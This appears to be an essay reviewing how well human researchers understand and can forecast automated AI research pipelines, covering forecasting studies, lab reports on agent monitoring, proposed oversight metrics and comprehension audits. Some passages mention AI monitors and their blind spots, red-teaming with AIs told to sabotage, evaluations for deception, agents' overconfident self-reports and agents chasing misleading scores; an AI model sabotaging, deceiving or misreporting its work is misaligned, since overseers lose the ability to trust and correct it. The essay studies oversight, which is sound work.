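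The progress of a single search may be particularly hard to predict. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models and statistical methods the first 5 to 20% of an AI research agent's run and had them predict the best score it had reached at each later point. No method did better than assuming that the best score would never change. Progress came in steps with long flat stretches between them, and the language models predicted rises that didn't happen.

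The same models did better when they saw the beginnings of several runs on the same task. Their forecasts of the typical final score had about a third less error than a forecast of no further progress, and they ranked tasks fairly well by how much improvement remained. Similarly, the researcher might be unable to predict the result of tonight's search but know roughly how much a typical search of this kind is still likely to improve. To test that knowledge, experimenters should ask about the average of several searches.

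### Experts who directed a live coding agent

Jaffe and Sherburn's main experiment resembles a researcher's job more closely than answering questions about finished papers does. They hired 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to work on eight AI research tasks. The experts chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a coding agent wrote and ran the code. Twenty AI models did the experts' job under the same conditions, with the same coding agent and up to 40 hours of computing on one chip.

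The experts could watch an experiment's results as they came in, cancel it, or ask another AI model what the coding agent was doing. They kept much closer track of the agent than the models did. All 24 experts asked questions, with a median of 28 per attempt. The models asked questions in only 69% of their attempts, with a median of four in those attempts. In the best expert attempt on each task, the expert cancelled an average of 5.4 experiments, compared with 1.6 for Claude Opus 5.5, the best-performing model.

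The strongest experts also began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Another leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Knowing the size of this variation makes a researcher less likely to mistake a lucky run for a better recipe.

Even so, Opus 5.5 did better overall, using computing time about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at roughly a thirtieth of the average cost of an expert's attempt. Watching the agent closely evidently didn't make up for the model's advantage in choosing experiments.

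An expert who cancelled a run had presumably projected that it wasn't worth finishing, but the study did not record what she expected. Only models took part in the forecasting test. The experts also chose every experiment, so the agent could surprise them by how it carried out an experiment but not by which one it chose. None of these studies tested how well people supervising a live automated research pipeline could predict what it would do.

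The nearest human equivalent, which involves no AI, is *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked scientists leading clinical trials for the probability that their own trial would succeed on its main outcome, recruit enough patients and finish on time. They compared the Brier scores of 740 scientists with the score for always saying 50%. The scientists were too optimistic. Only 16.7% of those contacted replied, and pessimists may have been less likely to reply. Still, someone who has chosen a project and wants it to work may well forecast too optimistically, however closely she follows it. Experimenters could check for this by asking the researcher to make predictions about searches she didn't set up.

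### What past records add

The researcher's forecasts also depend on whether she can look up what happened on earlier nights. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such records help a language model make forecasts. They collected 2,653 records of experiments from nine research settings, ranging from training small language models to making a finished model run faster. A language model then predicted how much a proposed change would improve the result, with or without records of earlier experiments.

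They then calculated the rank correlation between the predicted order of the changes, from best to worst, and the real order.

| Records supplied | Settings tested | Correlation without records | Correlation with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same setting | 5 | 0.506 | 0.774 |
| From other settings only | 5 | 0.628 | 0.729 |

The records also helped the model choose experiments. The model picked three changes out of sixteen, and lost some of the possible improvement when it missed the best one. Records from the same setting reduced this loss by an average of 58%, and records from other settings reduced it by 52%.

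Records improved predictions more than extra reasoning did. In one setting, raising Claude Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest without records increased the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65. With records, the correlation was 0.89 even at the lowest level. Wang and colleagues tried 13 models in that setting, and the worst model with records did better than the best model without them.

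Records from other settings can mislead a forecaster who doesn't consider how those settings differ from the new one. One proposed change was a variant of Muon, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training). Similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere, so a simple method that averaged the most similar past cases predicted an improvement. But the new setting already used Muon, and the change made the result worse. Opus 5, which had no records, had predicted almost exactly that result.

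People might benefit less from past results than models do, because models can read hundreds of records at once. But a supervisor who understands tonight's search well may still forecast badly if she can't see past results. Experimenters should therefore give her the same records as anyone they compare her with.

### Predicting nature and predicting the agents

The researcher's forecasts combine two kinds of knowledge. She has to predict what happens when someone trains a model with a given recipe, and she has to predict which recipes the agents will choose and how they will carry them out.

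Once an experiment is specified precisely, its result depends mostly on nature rather than on who runs it. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) show this in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, where two AI models carried out the same ideas for improving a machine-learning program. In 58 of 66 cases the two results were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other, and in 25 they were identical. The exceptions included vague ideas, such as adding more data without specifying which, and a case where one model stopped training too early.

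In the main test, five models predicted the effects of 288 ideas that AI models had proposed. The best, Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas, but its forecasts accounted for only about half of the variation in the size of the change. All five models underestimated large changes. Someone who gives her agents precise instructions faces a similar forecasting problem, but if she tells them to "try some better data", she also has to predict what they will do.

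Many questions about a pipeline involve both. The researcher gave the night's winner a 20% chance of beating her old recipe in a two-day trial. Suppose she reasoned like this:

- The winner will probably cut the learning rate early (90%). If so, it has a 15% chance of beating the old recipe.
- If the winner is something else (10%), it has a 65% chance.

Her overall forecast is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.65, or 20%. Suppose the agents abandon the early cut, and a recipe with a new data mixture wins the night but loses the trial. Her overall forecast still gets a good score of 0.04, although she was badly wrong about what the agents would do. Her 90% forecast for an early cut, scored separately, gets a poor 0.81.

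Experimenters can test the two kinds of knowledge separately. To test how well a supervisor predicts nature, they can show her a recipe and ask how well it will do. To test how well she predicts the agents, they can show her the scores so far and ask what the agents will try next.

A supervisor could ask the agents for forecasts, but she would have to treat them with caution. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to estimate their chances of completing a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. An agent that predicted 77% for every task but succeeded on only 22% of them would have a Brier score of 0.47, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 50%. Estimates that agents made before starting tended to distinguish successes from failures better than their reviews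 of finished work did, though the difference wasn't always significant. It might therefore help to ask agents for estimates before they start, and to check how their past estimates turned out.

### Choosing a fair comparison

Beating the base-rate forecaster shows that the researcher knows something about tonight, but not whether automation has made her predictions worse. Suppose she averages 0.21 over many nights, and an equally expert colleague spends each whole evening reading the log and answers the same questions. If the colleague also averages 0.21, closer attention would apparently not have helped her. If the colleague averages 0.12, the log contained useful information that she missed.

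A model can read the whole log in less time than a colleague can, and its score gives another estimate of how much can be predicted from the log. But the model may outscore the researcher because it draws on more knowledge of machine learning than she has, even if she has kept track of the search. It may also predict the agents' choices well because it would make the same ones, particularly if the agents run on the same model.

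The best test of the out-of-the-loop problem is to compare the researcher's predictions when she supervises agents with her predictions when she does the work by hand. Experimenters could prepare two similar lists of experiments. She would launch one list herself, reading each result as it came in, and supervise the agents as they worked through the other. She would answer the same kinds of question about both lists, and half of the participants would start with the agents. The lists need to be fixed because on an ordinary night without agents she would run fewer experiments and choose them herself, which would make the next one easier to predict. If her forecasts were clearly worse for the agents' list, that would be good evidence that handing over the work had weakened her projection of the results. Since fixed lists leave the agents nothing to choose, experimenters would still need the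 informed colleague to judge how well she predicts the agents' choices.

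## What a supervisor of automated AI research needs to know

The researcher has ten minutes for a log that an expert colleague could spend all evening reading, so she has to decide what to look for. Endsley's method of goal-directed task analysis helps by starting from the decisions a person has to make and working back to the information those decisions require.

### From decisions to requirements

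An analyst interviews experienced people, breaks their main goal into smaller ones, and asks what they would ideally want to know before each decision. The analyst then sorts the answers into perception, comprehension and projection, and asks other experts to correct the list. Experimenters can use the list to prepare SAGAT probes.

Interviewers ask supervisors about their goals because people who describe their screens will mention only what the screens show. A supervisor whose display omits crashed runs, for example, might never list them. The analysis includes only information that can change from one night to the next, so it leaves out lasting knowledge such as what a learning rate is.

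The table below applies the method to the overnight search. It is an illustration based on the example, without the interviews a real analysis would need.

| Decision | What she must perceive | What she must comprehend | What she must project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the search continue | Which runs finished or crashed, the best scores and the queue | Whether the scores are a fair guide to the full run | Whether anything the agents try by morning could change her choice of recipe |
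| Redirect the agents | Their current instructions and what they have already tried | What makes the scores misleading | How the agents will respond to new instructions, including any new shortcut |
| Stop the search | The computing time left, and whether every agent has obeyed the command to stop | Whether the fault spoils the whole search or only some runs | What the remaining hours would produce if she did nothing |
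| Accept a recipe | Its exact settings, the size of the model and the text used for scoring | Why it scored well, and whether its lead is larger than chance variation | Whether it will beat her old recipe over several weeks |

Stopping the agents takes less knowledge than redirecting them. The supervisor can stop the search once she knows that the rest of the night isn't worth paying for, but to redirect it she also has to know what is going wrong and how the agents will react. All four decisions depend partly on whether the scores can be trusted, so she should probably settle that first.

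Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, point out that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise when to act and the control to do so. They also distinguish correcting individual outputs as they appear from redesigning the system after watching it for longer. The researcher can stop tonight's search from her laptop, but replacing the one-hour test may take a week and her colleagues' agreement. In a team, different people can cover different rows of the table if each knows whom to ask about the rest.

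The method's main weakness is that experts list only what they know to ask about. Few people have supervised automated research for long, and a fault nobody has seen before won't appear in any cell. The researcher should therefore spend some of her ten minutes on runs chosen at random.

### What laboratories say about their own practice

Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports Anthropic's announcement that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), dates this figure to August 2026 and puts the February figure below 1%. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

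To produce these figures, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, messages and documents, then sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. The 26% therefore depends on Claude's judgement of its own role.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote the definition of "leads", in which the AI completes most of the task "from a high-level ask" while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. They object that this definition doesn't require the person to understand the work. Correcting an agent's course takes some awareness of where it is going, but the definition doesn't say how much, and someone who never made a correction could still count as supervising.

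Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also covers how well the company oversees its agents. IT之家 reports some of the results. One automatic monitor checks actions before agents take them, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a further check. Software then chooses about 50 of these for human review. The monitors check for dangerous actions, so they would not be expected to flag agents that were harmlessly pursuing a misleading score.

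Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, and some staff describe losing touch with the work. One employee had not written any code for about five months. Another said of days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

Bodkin and colleagues quote similar statements from OpenAI researchers. Daniel Selsam wrote that his colleagues increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world", and that he barely looks at raw code. Another, who posts as "roon", wrote that staff have little choice but to ask one model to read another's output, although people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

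These are the impressions of a few people, and nobody tested what they knew. In an earlier survey by Anthropic, most employees said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work, and that using Claude generally involved active supervision. Few of the requirements in the table call for reading code, so giving it up matters less than it may seem to. Selsam's remark about perception is more worrying, because a supervisor who learns everything from a model can't tell what it left out.

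A project that Anthropic describes shows why the comprehension column matters. Agents worked on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they recovered of the performance gap between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week, while the agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products. Someone deciding whether to adopt the agents' method would have needed to know that, and could not have learned it from the score.

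### Metrics for oversight

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. They define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. The "oversight gap" is the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. Ten of the metrics bear on this gap:

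| Metric | What it records | Level of awareness it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Human–AI comparisons | Whether people working with AI do better at research tasks than AI alone | None |
| Oversight red-teaming | How often oversight systems catch an AI that testers have told to sabotage the work | Perception, if people do the catching |
| Misalignment evaluations | Whether models tend to deceive, cheat or sabotage | None |
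| Staff surveys | How much staff think AI helps them, including with oversight | None, because staff rate themselves |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | What AI contributed to a decision and how people oversaw it | None directly |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, including reviewing AI output | None, though perception takes time |
| Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI output, how people reviewed it and when the defects came to light | Perception and comprehension, after the event |
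| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research, and how the company found them | Perception, for the attempts it found |
| Headcount and performance | How many researchers a company has, and how their performance varies | None |
| Permission lists | What AI may do without approval | None, though a list helps a supervisor project what an agent could do |

Retrospectives come closest to measuring a supervisor's awareness, because when a defect passes human review, the reviewer either missed it or didn't grasp its importance. But they can't show which, and in the overnight search the defect would take three weeks to appear. They also wouldn't reveal that a researcher had read nothing if her recipe happened to work, because there would be no defect to find.

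Surveys are easier to run but harder to interpret. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. It concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing, and partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions (METR, 2026).

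None of the ten metrics tests whether a supervisor can predict what an automated pipeline will do. The closest is a suggested survey question about how much staff expect AI tools to speed up AI progress over the next six months, which someone could answer well without knowing what her own agents will do tonight.

### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues want independent auditors to question people about the research they are responsible for. The auditors would examine one "contribution" at a time, such as a completed experiment with its conclusions or a change to a training recipe. A contribution can include hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, no matter how much of it AI did.

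Auditors work inside the company for months and follow its projects. They choose some contributions at random and others because they are important or show warning signs, such as more code but fewer review comments. They study the chosen work before telling the people responsible, then meet with them at short notice.

Contributors answer questions in a meeting that resembles the oral defence of a thesis and might last up to ninety minutes. They explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it fails and how it changed. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or answer for them. They also have to say if they learned something only after finishing the work. Each important question needs a good answer from at least one person in the room.

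Auditors expect a thorough understanding of the design, the code's behaviour and the research process, but only "good familiarity" with the findings and their analysis. They don't expect anyone to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field knows. They give one of three grades: a pass, a conditional pass that requires improvements, or a failure.

After a failure, the company pauses all releases, even internal ones, of any system that depends on the contribution until the contributors show that they understand it. After repeated failures, the company suspends the whole unit's authority to release systems and may require it to withdraw earlier releases. Contributors can appeal to a review board, and a failure should not affect their performance reviews.

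Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented team whose software tests many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one. The team leader explains the design well and says that the ranking excludes any run that ends early. An auditor asks to see where this happens. The code instead fills in an unfinished run's missing scores with the median of the finished runs' scores, so a crashed run could win. Nobody knows whether this has happened, and the team fails. The team would have passed if a general account of the software had been enough, and the auditor found the problem only by asking a follow-up question.

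In their other invented example, an engineer reruns a test after a strange result, discards the first run as an outlier and admits that she can't justify doing so. She passes, because the audit doesn't fail people for errors of scientific judgement that they can recognise and reason about.

This distinction would be hard to apply in the overnight search. Suppose the researcher can explain every setting of the winning recipe and how the agents found it, but believes that one-hour scores carry over to long runs. An auditor could call this a meaningfully wrong answer about the findings and fail her, or call it an error of judgement and pass her with advice. An auditor who passes her will have approved someone who lacks the comprehension she most needs.

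### Evidence from open-source projects

To show that human review is under strain, Bodkin and colleagues analysed code changes in 2,135 public repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026.

Regular contributors submitted more code, with a median increase of 183%. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The review rate for changes with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted projects by their number of contributors. By June 2026, the number of comments reviewers wrote per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes with traces of AI and to 46% for the others.

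Each line of code now gets fewer human comments than it used to. The increase in code could explain much of this decline, though reviewers may also be paying less attention. If they had written as many comments as before on 2.83 times as much code, the rate would have fallen to about 35% of its earlier level. This comparison is rough because the increase was measured for regular contributors, while the comment rates cover a wider group.

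Comments also don't reliably show whether a reviewer understood a change, since a reviewer can understand it and say nothing, or comment on its spelling without understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues treat such figures as hints about where to audit, and note that public projects differ from the private work of leading laboratories.

### How many audits it takes

Suppose that a share p of a laboratory's contributions would fail an audit. A contribution chosen at random passes with probability 1 − p. If the results are independent, all n audits pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one failure is:

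1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Bodkin and colleagues calculate that 17 audits per quarter have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if 25% of contributions would fail. This is correct, since 0.75¹⁷ is about 0.0075, which gives a 99.2% chance. Sixteen audits would fall just short of 99%.

The same 17 audits are much less likely to catch rarer failures. They have an 83% chance of finding at least one if the failure rate is 10%, and a 58% chance if it is 5%. Even if all 17 contributions pass, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 16%, because at that rate all 17 would pass about one time in twenty.

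Failures probably cluster, since a team that has stopped reading its agents' work is likely to fail repeatedly. Clustering does little harm if auditors choose contributions at random from the whole laboratory. But auditors need time to learn about each area, so they may concentrate on a few teams. Suppose a quarter of teams would fail every audit and the rest would always pass. If the auditors draw all 17 contributions from four teams, they have only a 68% chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of including a team that fails. Drawing them from 17 different teams would bring that chance back to 99%.

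The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only 60% of them, a true rate of 25% looks like 15%, and the chance of detection with 17 audits drops to about 94%. The chance of detection can stay high even when auditors miss quite a few failures, provided that they don't miss them in every team for the same reason.

### Costs, access and rehearsed answers

Bodkin and colleagues have not yet tried the audits at a laboratory. They propose a pilot of at least 22 audits, which would take two auditors about three months of full-time work. They estimate 1,000 hours for the auditors and 150 for laboratory staff, not counting the time to set up access. This comes to about 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit, which is little time for a company that trains large models. Binding audits would be a greater burden, because failing one could delay a release.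 Laboratories may also struggle to find auditors who know enough and don't depend on them for income.

Anthropic has already given outsiders close access. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. Comprehension audits might work under similar terms, because the auditors would see the evidence and could stop a release. The public would largely have to trust the auditors.

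Contributors might prepare for an audit by asking an AI to teach them the work the night before. Short notice and follow-up questions make this harder, and contributors who don't fear punishment have less reason to do it. But someone who studies hard for a day may understand the work by the time of the audit, and auditors would then have to judge from old notes and messages whether she understood it when she approved it. A fluent person with good notes may also do better in the audit than a colleague who knew more but wrote less down.

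The prospect of an audit may still be useful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automation more carefully.

If a pilot audit finds no gaps in understanding, this could mean either that staff understand their work or that the audit can't detect when they don't. To tell these apart, auditors could also question people who had only read an AI-written summary of the work, without knowing which people those were. If these people passed as often as the real contributors, the audit would be measuring how well people can talk about a summary.

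### Adding forecasts to the audit

The proposed questions are mostly about what contributors did and why. Asking how a system fails comes close to projection, but contributors don't have to predict a result that nobody knows yet. An auditor could add questions like these for the overnight search:

| Forecast question | When the answer is known | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| How much will the one-hour score fall if the winning recipe cuts the learning rate late instead of early? | During the meeting | Whether she knows why the recipe scored well |
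| If the agents may not cut the learning rate early, what will they change instead? | Within a few hours | Whether she can predict the effect of an intervention |
| Will the recipe beat her old one in a two-day trial? | Two days later | Whether she knows what the score is worth |

The auditors could start the first test at the beginning of a ninety-minute meeting and have the result before it ends. Nobody can look up the answer in advance, although someone who has just studied the recipe could work it out.

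To find out what she understood at the time, the laboratory could have her record forecasts whenever she accepts a recipe, before she knows whether there will be an audit. Auditors could later score them against the results and against simple base rates. A dated forecast is better evidence of what she understood than her later memory of it.

Forecasts alone probably shouldn't decide a grade, because some results would surprise even a colleague who had studied the whole log. Auditors should choose the questions, or contributors will tend to forecast what they already know.

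### Whether checking the output is enough

Some of this effort may be unnecessary. People rely on many things they don't understand, and a researcher can use a two-day trial to reject a bad recipe without knowing why it is bad.

AI reviewers can also find faults that people miss. Anthropic reports that an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents before they reached users. Chan and colleagues add that agents leave extensive logs and that companies can monitor agents continuously, which human staff wouldn't accept. They also say automated tools may eventually oversee research better or more cheaply than people do.

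AI may even be better than human researchers at choosing the direction of research. Anthropic examined 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unproductive detour, and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude model acting as judge preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the human choice left room for improvement, so the figure doesn't show that the model has better judgement overall. But Jaffe and Sherburn's experts also used computing time less efficiently than the best model did, even though they followed a coding agent more closely.

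Bodkin and colleagues reply that until someone proves AI review adequate, it can't replace human understanding. Human review doesn't meet that standard either, since people had missed the bugs in Anthropic's analysis. A better reply is that a check finds only the kind of fault it tests for. Someone has to realise that a one-hour score may not carry over to a long run before thinking of a two-day trial. An AI reviewer could suggest the trial, but if it runs on the same model as the agents, it may share their mistaken assumption.

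Anthropic says people are still better than AI at picking worthwhile problems, judging whether a result is reliable and recognising when to abandon an approach. Those judgements depend on comprehension and projection much more than on reading code.

Reliable checks can reduce what a supervisor needs to know. If the researcher always runs a two-day trial that predicts the full run well, she can reject a bad recipe without knowing why it scored well. She still needs to know why if she wants to redirect the agents, because otherwise they may spend the next night finding another recipe that fails the trial.
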